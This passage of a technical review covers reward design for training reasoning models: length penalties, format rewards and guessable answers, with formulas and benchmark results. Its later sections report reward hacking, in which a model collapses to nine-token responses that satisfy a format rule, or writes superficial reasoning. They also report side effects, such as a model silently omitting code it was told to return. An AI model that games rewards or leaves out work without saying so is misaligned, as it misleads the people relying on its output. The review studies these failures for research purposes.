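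Separate normalisation can also give a long correct response a negative advantage. In the earlier group of three correct responses and one wrong, suppose a correct response earns an extra point if it has no more than 4,000 tokens, and one correct response is longer than that. The long response gets +0.58 for correctness and −1 for length, which sum to −0.42 with equal weights. Ordinary GRPO would give it −0.30.

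The experiments used a length reward of one point for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both methods, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to earn nearly all of this reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness recovered better with separate normalisation. With the 7-billion-parameter R1 imitator, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses went over the limit. Paying the length reward only to correct responses changed much more, as the results on AIME 2024 show:

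| Who can earn the length reward | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, separate normalisation | Over the limit, GRPO | Over the limit, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any response | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Correct responses only | 53.3% | 57.7% | 29.2% | 12.3% |

The untrained model scored 55.4 per cent and went over the limit 85.6 per cent of the time. Only the two fixes together improved on its accuracy, which suggests that they address different problems. The correct-only reward stops the model earning points for short wrong answers, and separate normalisation keeps the two signals from being mixed before GRPO scales them.

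### Adjusting the coefficient to accuracy

Lee and colleagues' own repair, ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), changes the coefficient as training goes on. A wrong response gets no length term, and a correct one earns

$$r = 1+\alpha_t\,\frac{\log\big(1+5(1-L/B_t)\big)}{\log 6}$$

The budget B<sub>t</sub> is 85 per cent of the recent average length of correct responses, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The logarithm is undefined for responses 20 per cent or more over budget, so the code presumably limits it. The coefficient α<sub>t</sub> starts at 0.02 and grows by 2 per cent at each adjustment while accuracy holds. It shrinks by 5 per cent if accuracy has dropped by two points or more over the past 100 steps.

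ACOER scored 88.4 per cent on the 500 competition-style questions with 2,134 tokens, 62 per cent fewer than the untrained model. On the hardest questions, level five, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent. Plain GRPO with no length term kept accuracy at 88.8 per cent and still cut length by 26 per cent. The ACOER result comes from one run, and one of the two runs with a fixed correct-only bonus was also stable, so the result doesn't establish that the adjustments prevent collapse. They may not be able to, because α<sub>t</sub> cancels in an all-correct group, so reducing it eases the pressure on length only in mixed groups.

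SmartThinker sets the coefficient separately for each group. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, first estimate the length at which the model is most likely to be right. If all the responses in a group have mean length μ<sub>1</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>1</sub>, and the correct ones have μ<sub>2</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub>, the target is

$$L^{*}=\mu_2-(\mu_1-\mu_2)\,\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}$$

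This assumes bell-shaped distributions and σ<sub>1</sub> greater than σ<sub>2</sub>. If all responses average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation (σ<sub>1</sub>) of 2,000, and correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation (σ<sub>2</sub>) of 1,000, the target is 4,667. Hu and colleagues call the assumption highly idealised. The estimates must be noisy, because each of their groups has only eight responses, and often not all of them are correct.

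Only correct responses longer than the target lose reward. If d<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens by which correct response i overshoots, and zero for every other response, then

$$r_i = c_i-\lambda d_i,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\text{share of wrong responses}}{d_{\text{largest}}-d_{\text{average}}}$$

This is the largest coefficient that gives no correct response a negative advantage. With a target of 2,000 tokens, the rewards in the earlier mixed group become 1, 1, 0.67 and 0. Their average is 0.67, so the long correct response gets an advantage of zero. If every response is correct, λ is zero, and if every response is wrong, there are no overshoots. The rule therefore removes both problems, but it also removes any direct pressure to shorten responses to the easiest questions, where shortening is safest.

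For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 60.7 to 61.9 per cent, while response length fell from 9,980 to 5,169 tokens. A version with a fixed coefficient scored 57.5 per cent with 3,644 tokens. Its lower accuracy may come from the much shorter responses as well as from discouraging correct answers. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 7-billion-parameter model went from 35.0 to 40.8 per cent, or seven more correct responses out of 120 (four for each of 30 questions).

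Peng and colleagues adjust the pressure in the opposite direction. They compute a separate length advantage among the correct responses only:

$$A_i = A^{\text{correct}}_i-\beta\,\frac{n}{G}\big(s_i-\bar{s}_{\text{others}}\big)$$

Here s<sub>i</sub> is a score between 0 and 1 that rises with length relative to the other correct responses, and s̄<sub>others</sub> is the average score of those others. The factor n/G weakens the penalty on hard questions and leaves it at full strength when every response is correct. SmartThinker applies no length penalty when all responses are correct, but when only two of eight are correct, it can remove all the credit for the longer one.

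In the mixed group, Peng and colleagues' formula with β = 0.2 gives the long correct response an advantage of +0.26, so the update still reinforces it, though a large enough β could make the advantage negative. In all-correct groups, the advantages still depend only on length, but β limits their size because the method doesn't divide the final advantages by their spread.

Training with the length term gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 an average accuracy of 68.5 per cent on four benchmarks with 4,908 tokens, compared with 68.1 per cent and 6,061 tokens for similar training without the term. Removing the n/G factor lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5 to 21.9 per cent, while keeping the factor but including wrong responses in the length comparison lowered it to 25.4 per cent. For hard questions, relaxing the penalty seems to have mattered more than leaving wrong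 responses out of the length comparison.

### Multiplying rewards instead of adding them

Li and colleagues' method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), multiplies the task reward R by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha L_i/\bar{L}}$$

L̄ is now the average length of all the responses in the group. A wrong response with R = 0 stays at zero whatever its length, so groups with only wrong responses contribute no learning signal. When rewards are only 0 or 1, this is equivalent to applying the length term only to correct responses. The two methods differ when scores are graded, such as those from a learned reward model, and there is no clear line between right and wrong. Length then matters little when the score is low and more when it is high. In Li and colleagues' tests with a learned reward model, penalties that applied only above a score threshold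 did worse than plain GRPO at every threshold they tried.

The method needs nonnegative rewards. If a wrong answer scored −1, multiplying by a smaller factor would give longer responses higher rewards. With α = 0.33, the longest of the four wrong responses at the start would get an advantage of +1.25, and the length term would again dominate the update.

Multiplication doesn't solve the problem of all-correct groups either. Li and colleagues prove that, however small α is, some correct responses in such a group must get negative advantages unless all the lengths are equal. They therefore remove groups in which every response earns the top reward. For mixed groups, they choose the largest α that almost always gives a top-scoring response of average length a non-negative advantage. For mathematics, this was 0.33. A longer correct response can still get a negative advantage. In the earlier mixed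 group, if the wrong response has 4,000 tokens, the long correct one scores 0.60 against an average of 0.58, so its advantage is slightly positive, but it would be negative at α = 0.5.

With the 7-billion-parameter R1 imitator, the results were:

| Test | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GR3 | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 57.1% | 60.1% | 11,079 | 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 44.7% | 46.9% | 12,540 | 8,582 |
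| 500 competition-style questions | 92.1% | 94.0% | 5,006 | 1,764 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 42.4% | 41.6% | 10,956 | 7,504 |

Length fell by the largest proportion on the competition-style questions, which the model nearly always gets right. The model evidently still learned to be brief on easy questions even though all-correct groups were removed from training, so what it learned from mixed groups must have carried over to them.

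## Rewards that favour shorter chains, and what they cost

A reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens to add 2 and 3. Every token takes computing time and keeps the user waiting, so developers often add a length penalty to the correctness reward. Deciding what counts as too long is hard, because a chain that is wasteful for simple arithmetic may be too short for an olympiad problem.

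### Comparing correct responses with one another

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise only correct responses. If the correct responses to a question have mean length μ and standard deviation s, a response of L tokens earns

$$r = 1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{s}\right)\ \text{if correct, and 0 if wrong}, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

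The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a correct response of average length earns 0.90, one a standard deviation longer earns 0.85, and one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95. A correct response of any length earns at least 1 − α, which is more than a wrong one earns.

Measuring length separately for each question keeps the penalty from falling mostly on hard questions, whose correct solutions are usually long. But, like the reward of Han and colleagues, the penalty doesn't shrink as responses become more alike.

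The method is called RLOO-LP, where LP stands for length penalty. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) is an alternative to GRPO that computes a response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other responses in its group. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so α still controls the size of the penalty when every response is correct. In the earlier group with correct responses of 2,000, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens and one wrong response, the long correct one gets an advantage of +0.22 at α = 0.2. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) uses RLOO for its own length penalty because GRPO had collapsed abruptly under such penalties in other teams' runs.

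After 100 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter R1 imitator used about half as many tokens on GSM8K with similar accuracy. On MATH it used 30 per cent fewer and lost 1 per cent in accuracy, and on AIME 2024 it used 16 per cent fewer with slightly higher accuracy. Arora and Zanette also argue mathematically that maximising this reward need not reduce accuracy, but only in a simplified setting where the model can learn a correct response to every question. A real model can't, so it may face a trade-off between accuracy and length.

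### Scaling the penalty by how easy the question is

The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) of Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, charges more per token on questions that the model usually gets right:

$$r = c-\beta L\,\max\!\left(p,\ \frac{1}{G}\right)$$

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the share of the group's G responses that are correct. The penalty per token is 16 times as large on a question the model always solves as on one it solves once in 16 tries. The paper's abstract describes the penalty as inversely related to the solve rate, but the formula multiplies by it. Unlike RLOO-LP, ALP applies its length penalty to wrong responses too.

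Xiang and colleagues applied ALP to DeepScaleR-1.5B, which is the small R1 imitator after further reinforcement learning. ALP halved the number of tokens with little loss of accuracy. After ALP training, the model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30 per cent of problems as on the easiest 30 per cent, up from 2.41 times before.

The difficulty weighting may not have produced this result. The training used GRPO with β = 0.0000001, so if L counts raw tokens, a response 4,000 tokens longer than another loses at most 0.0004 more points, which is negligible in a group with both right and wrong answers. The penalty then matters only in groups that are all right or all wrong, where GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels both β and p. It would still affect easy questions more overall, because more of their groups are all correct. But it would also apply at full strength to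 questions the model never solves, which is the opposite of what the formula was designed to do.

### Competing with the shortest correct response so far

RLOO-LP compares responses within one group, so if all of them are long, a long response can still earn the top reward. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, short for History-Aware Policy Optimization, instead keep a record for each question. They store the length h of the shortest correct response that the model has produced so far, and compute

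$$f=\cos\!\left(\min\!\left(\frac{\pi L}{2h},\ \pi\right)\right), \qquad r=\begin{cases}1+w\max(f,\,-0.7) & \text{if correct}\\ w\min(f,\,0) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

Until the model first solves the question, there is no length term. With the default weight w = 1, the rewards are:

| Length of the response | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Half of h | 1.71 | 0 |
| Equal to h | 1.00 | 0 |
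| One and a half times h | 0.30 | −0.71 |
| Twice h or more | 0.30 | −1.00 |

Short wrong responses are not penalised, because they may be attempts at a shorter solution that will eventually work. The weakness is that h can only fall, so a single lucky guess with hardly any reasoning lowers it for the rest of training. Every sound solution about one and a half times as long as that guess, or longer, then earns the minimum.

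Huang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 questions and, usefully, repeated each run without the length term. The table gives average accuracy and length on GSM8K, the 500 competition-style questions and AIME 2024:

| Starting model | Untrained | Trained for correctness only | Trained with the length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 imitator, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.1%, 7,710 tokens | 66.0%, 5,674 tokens | 62.2%, 3,937 tokens |
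| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 70.8%, 4,764 tokens | 71.6%, 4,355 tokens | 66.3%, 3,205 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 42.5%, 1,681 tokens | 43.5%, 844 tokens | 41.0%, 694 tokens |

The paper's headline result for the R1 imitator is a 49 per cent cut in length with a 2-point loss of accuracy, relative to the untrained model. But training for correctness alone cut length by 26 per cent and raised accuracy. Compared with that run, adding the length term cut tokens by 31 per cent and lowered accuracy by nearly 4 points. This comparison is fairer, but papers on length penalties often omit it.

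Reducing w did not soften the penalty's effect. Average accuracy fell from 62.2 per cent at w = 1 to 59.6 per cent at w = 0.5 and 59.0 per cent at w = 0.1, while average length changed little. Huang and colleagues suspect that GRPO's normalisation is responsible.

### Penalising only responses near the limit

The penalty in *DAPO* (2025) has a different purpose. Counting every cut-off response as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound so far, adds noise to the training signal. DAPO therefore lowers the reward gradually as a response approaches the limit of 20,480 tokens:

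$$r^{\text{len}}=\begin{cases}0 & L\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<L\le 20{,}480\\[6pt] -1 & L>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

This penalty is added to the reward of +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. Responses shorter than 16,384 tokens receive no length penalty. DAPO also discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, so length differences within those groups can't dominate the update.

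With the base model Qwen2.5-32B, leaving cut-off responses out of the loss raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36 per cent. Changing the clipping limits then raised it to 38 per cent, and adding the gradual penalty raised it to 41. The team kept each change when adding the next, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

### A matched comparison of penalty strengths

Papers that propose a penalty usually compare it with models that other teams trained on different data. Nohara and colleagues kept the training set-up fixed and varied only the method and strength of length control. They used three small models: the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 imitator, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Every mathematics run used the same questions, with 16 responses to each and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. All runs on the same model had the same number of steps.

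On the R1 imitator, they tested RLOO-LP, ALP and a method called DRPO, which gives shorter correct responses more weight but never discourages a correct response. They also trained it with GRPO's and DAPO's averaging rules, without a penalty. On the other two models, they compared ALP at several strengths with DAPO's rule alone. They tested all the resulting models on four mathematics benchmarks, sampling 64 responses per problem on three and 16 on the fourth.

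Accuracy often peaked at a middle length. For the R1 imitator, this happened on all four benchmarks and with each of the three penalties. DRPO showed the same pattern, so penalties that discourage long correct responses can't be the only cause of the lower accuracy at short lengths. After separate training on code, the model also did best at a middle length on two programming benchmarks.

The largest effect was on Qwen3-4B-Base. On AIME 2024, it scored 24.7 per cent with about 6,600 tokens under the best ALP setting, compared with 19.5 per cent with over 12,000 tokens without a penalty. The accuracy difference equals about one and a half of the exam's 30 problems. Halving the length would be a good result even if accuracy had stayed the same.

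Qwen3-1.7B showed a weaker pattern. Among its ALP runs, accuracy peaked slightly at a medium length on three of the four benchmarks, but the model trained without a penalty matched or slightly beat that peak. On AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen models, from 27.4 to 35.6 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base. A developer who chose the penalty for Qwen3-4B-Base by its AIME 2024 score would probably have lost accuracy on AIME 2025. Nohara and colleagues think even the models' longest responses were too short for extra length to start reducing accuracy on those problems.

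To explain the peak, they grouped the responses to each problem by final answer and looked at the most common one. This answer kept getting more accurate as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of single responses levelled off or fell, but a growing share of responses gave some other answer.

An invented example with two problems shows how a model with shorter chains can have higher accuracy even though its most common answer is right less often. Suppose this model gets the first problem right 90 per cent of the time, but gets the second right only 5 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer in the other 95 per cent. Its accuracy is 47.5 per cent, and its most common answer is right only on the first problem. A model with longer chains gets each problem right 45 per cent of the time, and its wrong responses are spread over many different answers. Its accuracy is 45 per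 cent, but its most common answer is right on both problems.

Answers scattered at short lengths as well as long ones. On the 500 competition-style questions, answers from the R1 imitator and Qwen3-1.7B scattered least near the length at which each model was most accurate. At short lengths, their answers varied because the models had not converged on one, and the most common answer was also wrong more often. For Qwen3-4B-Base, scatter only increased with length.

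The best length depends partly on how people use the model. Medium-length chains are often better for someone who reads a single response, while a system that samples many responses and takes a majority vote could benefit from longer ones.

Nohara and colleagues checked two simpler explanations on the R1 imitator. The peak remained when they doubled the context at test time to 64,000 tokens, so long responses were not failing just because they reached the context limit. It also remained when they compared runs after equal computing time, which gave the models with shorter responses more training steps. Chance differences between runs are harder to exclude, because training was not always stable. One ALP run failed, and they restarted it from scratch with the same settings.

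The best penalty strength varied with the method and the model. *LACONIC* (2026) removes part of the tuning by adjusting the penalty during training to hold an average length, though the developer still has to choose that length. With budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B's average length quickly fell to each target and stayed near it.

### Collapse under a penalty

A penalty that works at first can ruin a model if training continues. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with the same reward as RLOO-LP and α = 0.2. Accuracy began to fall after 40 steps. Their own method, GRPO-λ, ranks the questions in each batch by the share of correct responses and applies the length penalty only to the top 20 per cent. The other questions get the plain right-or-wrong reward. The results were:

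| Training | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 74.1%, 15,326 tokens | 95.4%, 2,370 tokens |
| GRPO without a penalty | 82.3% | 72.7%, 15,154 tokens | 95.8%, 2,355 tokens |
| Penalty on every question, before the collapse | 81.9% | 71.9%, 9,266 tokens | 95.4%, 1,323 tokens |
| Penalty on every question, as many steps as GRPO-λ | 68.5% | 32.1%, 2,037 tokens | 94.6%, 250 tokens |
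| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 74.4%, 8,714 tokens | 95.5%, 1,114 tokens |

The collapsed model lost more than half its accuracy on AIME but less than a point on grade-school problems. A team that monitored only easy questions would have seen responses become 90 per cent shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a similar threshold for a model's response length, below which accuracy falls sharply.

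Dai and colleagues blame the collapse on shortening responses to questions that the model can't yet solve reliably. GRPO-λ was still stable after 100 steps, which fits this explanation. But the questions it penalises are those most likely to have all-correct groups, where GRPO's pressure for brevity is strongest, so the method may help mainly by capping the number of groups that receive a length penalty. Dai and colleagues also report that accuracy was hard to maintain when they penalised too large a share of the questions, and that very easy training questions made chains collapse quickly.

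Length penalties can also end up lengthening responses. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with a reward of c − L/L<sub>max</sub> for both right and wrong answers. Qwen3-1.7B's response length collapsed after about 35 steps, and its accuracy then fell. Qwen3-4B's responses shortened at first, but its wrong responses later grew so much that average length rose again, and more responses lacked a readable final answer. He and colleagues suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. Qwen3-8B remained fairly stable.

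### Shortcuts and refusals outside mathematics

Because the penalty changes how a model works in general, its drawbacks may appear in tasks that were not part of training. Two researchers looked for such effects in Qwen3-4B. They trained it on 2,400 mathematics questions with the RLOO-LP reward, without dividing the advantages by the standard deviation, and saw no collapse. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, though they sampled only one response per problem.

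The model took more shortcuts after training. One test asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one. Before training, it checked the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. After training with α = 0.4, it was right in 84. In half of the failures, it had judged whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. When asked to go step by step, it checked word by word again, so it still had the skill but used it less readily.

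In a programming task, the model had to move one function out of a class and return the complete revised code. A more heavily penalised version often made the change but left out later functions that only needed copying, without mentioning the omission in its reasoning chain. Performance recovered fully when the researchers reordered the code so that a later function also needed editing.

On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the models more often refused bluntly instead of explaining why, though the total number of refusals changed only slightly. Responses to 100 ordinary chat prompts showed no clear difference in hallucination, confusion, tone or amount of information. The researchers judged none of the side effects critical, but they tested only small models.

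One welcome side effect was that, when a hint in a multiple-choice question changed the model's answer, the penalised model was more likely to say in its reasoning chain that it had relied on the hint. However, this result depends on the measure. In an earlier set of models trained with the same kind of penalty, honesty appeared to decline when every mention of the hint was counted, but to improve when only cases where the model relied on it were counted.

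### Testing whether longer or shorter reasoning helps

ALP is based on the assumption that hard questions need longer chains. He et al. tested this by sampling 64 responses per question from three untrained Qwen3 models. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses and lower for shorter or longer responses.

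Their method, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE), therefore lets the responses decide. It sorts the 16 responses to a question by length, splits them into a shorter and a longer half, and compares the accuracy of the two halves. The reward is

$$r_i=c_i+d\,\frac{L_i}{L_{\max}},\qquad d=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the shorter half is more accurate}\\ \phantom{-}0 & \text{if the halves are equally accurate}\\ +1 & \text{if the longer half is more accurate}\end{cases}$$

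If five of the eight shorter responses and three of the eight longer ones are correct, the length term is a penalty for the whole group. When all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the two halves have the same number of correct responses and the length term disappears. Length would otherwise decide the update in these groups, and part of CARE's success may come from preventing this alone.

He and colleagues trained the models on MATH and tested them on AIME 2025, AIME 2026, the 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament and the 500 competition-style questions. The averages were:

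| Model | Untrained | GRPO | ALP | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 42.3%, 9,862 tokens | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 54.9%, 7,389 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens | 58.8%, 8,292 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens |

On average, CARE produced the most accurate and shortest responses for every model. Plain GRPO achieved most of the reduction in tokens from the untrained models, probably because training responses were limited to 6,144 tokens and longer ones failed. CARE used 8 to 11 per cent fewer tokens than GRPO and scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher.

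The sign is a noisy estimate. When He and colleagues recomputed it from a random 8 of the 16 responses, it matched the original in about 74 per cent of cases where the original was not zero. The length term is also large enough to reward some wrong answers. If a quarter of the responses are correct, the average length is half the limit and d is +1, the average reward is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. A wrong response that nearly fills the limit gets almost 1, so GRPO makes it more likely. However, halving the length term gave worse average results for all three models.

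### A free allowance for a coding agent

*FrogNano* (2026), a report on a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, describes a simpler rule. Successful attempts get a free allowance of N tokens, and the penalty applies only to what goes beyond it:

$$r = 1-\alpha\ln\frac{n}{N}\quad\text{if } n>N,\ \text{and 1 otherwise}$$

The count n includes reasoning, ordinary text and the commands the agent sends to its tools, but not what the tools return. Because the penalty is logarithmic, going from N to 2N tokens adds the same penalty as going from 2N to 4N. Failed attempts receive no length penalty, so the agent can explore at length on tasks it hasn't yet solved.

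The training code filters groups by task success before it applies the length penalty. It therefore discards groups in which every attempt succeeded, and length affects the update only when some attempts in a group succeed and others fail. *FrogNano* doesn't use DAPO's penalty near the length limit or mask cut-off responses. An attempt that solves the task but hits a limit on tokens, turns or time earns a reward of 0.5.

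## Format rewards and answers that can be guessed

Like response length, the right layout or a guessed answer can earn a model reward without better reasoning. Developers use format rewards so that a program can find the final answer and readers can see the reasoning separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) uses a typical rule. A response earns 1 point for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required tags, 0.5 if one part of the layout is missing, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer earns a separate reward.

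Such a rule only matches patterns in the text, so it can confirm that the tags are present but not that the words between them relate to the question or the answer. Some developers add a minimum length. *TwiSTAR* (2026), which trains a recommendation model, deducts a point unless the reasoning section has at least 20 characters, so "I need to think now." would pass. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) sets the minimum at 100 characters to stop the model from writing almost nothing before its answer, but 100 characters of filler would still pass.

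Under GRPO, a format reward has the most influence early in training, when only some responses have the required tags. If every answer in a group is wrong at that stage, the format reward can determine the whole update, as a small length term can. Once every response has the tags, the format reward only discourages the model from dropping them.

Developers disagree about whether they need a format reward. *Think Twice* (2025) trained a model to judge which of two answers is better and found that, without format checks, the model skipped its reasoning and gave only the verdict. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports similar behaviour on medical questions, which extra reward terms reduced in two 3-billion-parameter models. *InftyThink+* (2026) uses no format reward. Its model reasons in rounds, and a program builds each new prompt from the tagged parts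 of the last output, so a badly formatted response never reaches an answer and earns little or nothing. The paper argues that a separate format reward could push training towards "superficial template matching".

*SAIL-RL* (2025) tries to make the content count as well. Its reward is

$$r = 0.9\,(r_{\text{judge}}\cdot r_{\text{think}}\cdot r_{\text{answer}})+0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

The first factor scores the model's decision whether to reason at all, the second scores the quality of the reasoning, and the third scores the answer. If any of them is zero, the response can earn at most 0.1 for its format, even if the model guessed the correct answer. But the reasoning needs a scorer, and using a judge model may bring back the length preferences described earlier.

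### A collapse to nine tokens

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a model that learned to satisfy the format reward without reasoning. Qwen3-8B received a research goal and descriptions of two competing methods, and had to choose which method had scored better on a benchmark. It gained 3 points for the right choice and lost 3 for the wrong one. It also gained or lost half a point for the reasoning tags and another half for the label "Answer:". The model was trained with DAPO, using groups of four responses and a limit of 3,600 tokens.

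After roughly 23,000 steps, responses suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Length then fell to 9 tokens, which was enough to satisfy the format rule and state a choice, and stayed there while the reward recovered to about its earlier level.

Mule and colleagues don't explain why the responses grew longer at first. If many of them hit the token limit before reaching an answer, they would have lost the answer reward and part of the format reward. Any very short response in the same group would have had a large advantage, which could explain why the length later fell so far.

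They call the result a clear case of reward hacking, but accuracy didn't suffer much. They counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the better method with the two descriptions in either order, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The model trained this way scored 72.7 per cent, compared with 25.3 per cent before training and 71.4 per cent for a model that kept its reasoning. A model trained by imitation to output only the choice scored highest, at 77.1 per cent. Written reasoning evidently wasn't necessary for accuracy on this task, and the reward gave no credit for it. The model therefore stopped explaining its predictions, although the team wanted explanations so that people could see the grounds for them.

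The team tried to restore the explanations by penalising responses shorter than 600 characters and increasing the penalty for drifting from the reference model, but the model repeated three or four sentences before giving its choice. Training it first to imitate a small set of written explanations worked better, and subsequent DAPO training kept the reasoning coherent.

From the same starting point, Dr. GRPO gradually shortened the reasoning to superficial claims, such as that one method was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Its accuracy was also 71.4 per cent, so a team that looked only at accuracy could not have told the coherent explanations from the superficial ones.

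### Lucky guesses as a training signal

A choice between two methods is easy to guess. If a model picks at random, 87.5 per cent of its groups of four answers will contain both right and wrong ones, and GRPO will update the model on all of those groups.

The same happens with ordinary multiple-choice questions. With four options and eight random guesses, all eight are wrong with probability 0.75⁸, or 10 per cent, and all eight are almost never right. About 90 per cent of groups therefore contain both right and wrong answers, compared with fewer than 1 per cent if a question had 1,000 equally plausible answers. In 27 per cent of the four-option groups, exactly one guess is right, and it gets the same advantage, +2.65, as a lone sound solution would.

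GRPO still reinforces reasoning over guessing as long as reasoning works better, and guessing mainly adds noise. Suppose half the responses to a question are guesses, which are right 25 per cent of the time, and half are reasoned, which are right 75 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so guesses score 0.25 below it on average and reasoned responses 0.25 above. Training reinforces the correct guesses but discourages the wrong ones, which are three times as common. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't reverse this.

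The risk is greater when the model's reasoning is right no more often than a guess. Reasoning then brings no more correctness reward than guessing, so a length penalty or a bias in the loss can determine whether the model keeps reasoning.

### Spurious advantage

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, use the term "spurious advantage" for the part of the training signal that comes from guessing. They split the probability p of a correct answer into two parts:

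$$p = p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g$$

Here p<sub>r</sub> is the probability that the model reasons its way to the answer, and p<sub>g</sub> is the probability that it gets the answer some other way when it doesn't. If reasoning succeeds 20 per cent of the time and the model otherwise guesses at random among four options, the probability of a correct answer, p, is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so half the correct answers are guesses. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct before training, guesses are estimated to make up 53 per cent of the correct answers on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra questions.

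The formula estimates a proportion and can't identify which responses were guesses. The AQuA estimate also assumes that the model picks at random whenever its reasoning fails, but a model that has ruled out two options is more likely to guess correctly.

Some questions can be guessed even when they don't list options. Wang, Basu and colleagues found that for 56 per cent of the MATH training questions, a random guess of the right type, such as a small whole number or a simple fraction, would be correct at least about 0.5 per cent of the time. For whole numbers between −10 and 10, the rate is 4.8 per cent. These rates are far below the 25 per cent for a random guess among four options, though some answers are more common than others, so favouring those would improve the odds.

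Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct response the same advantage. If n<sup>+</sup> responses in a group are correct and n<sup>−</sup> are wrong, the advantages are

$$A^{+}=1,\qquad A^{-}=-\frac{n^{+}}{n^{-}}$$

For a group of eight, this compares with GRPO as follows:

| Correct responses out of 8 | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | SignBalance, correct | SignBalance, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
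| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1 | −0.14 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +1 | −7 |

SignBalance multiplies every GRPO advantage in a group by the same number, √(n<sup>+</sup>/n<sup>−</sup>), so a correct guess still gets the same advantage as a sound derivation in the same group. The method gives less weight to questions with few correct responses, where guesses probably make up more of the successes, and more weight to questions that the model usually gets right. A rare real solution to a hard problem therefore also counts for less. Wang, Basu and colleagues describe the size of the advantage as independent of how many responses are correct, but this is true only of the correct responses, since a lone wrong response among eight gets an advantage of −7.

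They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model on MATH with groups of 16 and tested it on eight benchmarks. The table gives the average and four of the individual scores, in per cent:

| Test | GRPO | DAPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-Math (multiple choice) | 65.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| AQuA (multiple choice) | 29.5 | 36.2 | 35.4 |
| MMLU mathematics (multiple choice) | 52.9 | 55.9 | 54.1 |
| 500 competition-style questions | 56.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
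| Average of all eight | 34.2 | 36.3 | 36.6 |

SignBalance did better than GRPO on all three multiple-choice tests and worse on the competition-style questions. This supports the theory only weakly, because the SAT-Math gain is just four questions out of 64, and DAPO, which keeps GRPO's advantage formula, matched or beat SignBalance on each multiple-choice test. The training questions in MATH rarely list options, so the experiment didn't test training on multiple-choice questions, where the theory predicts the most harm. The team also selected each method's best checkpoint by its average on these same benchmarks.

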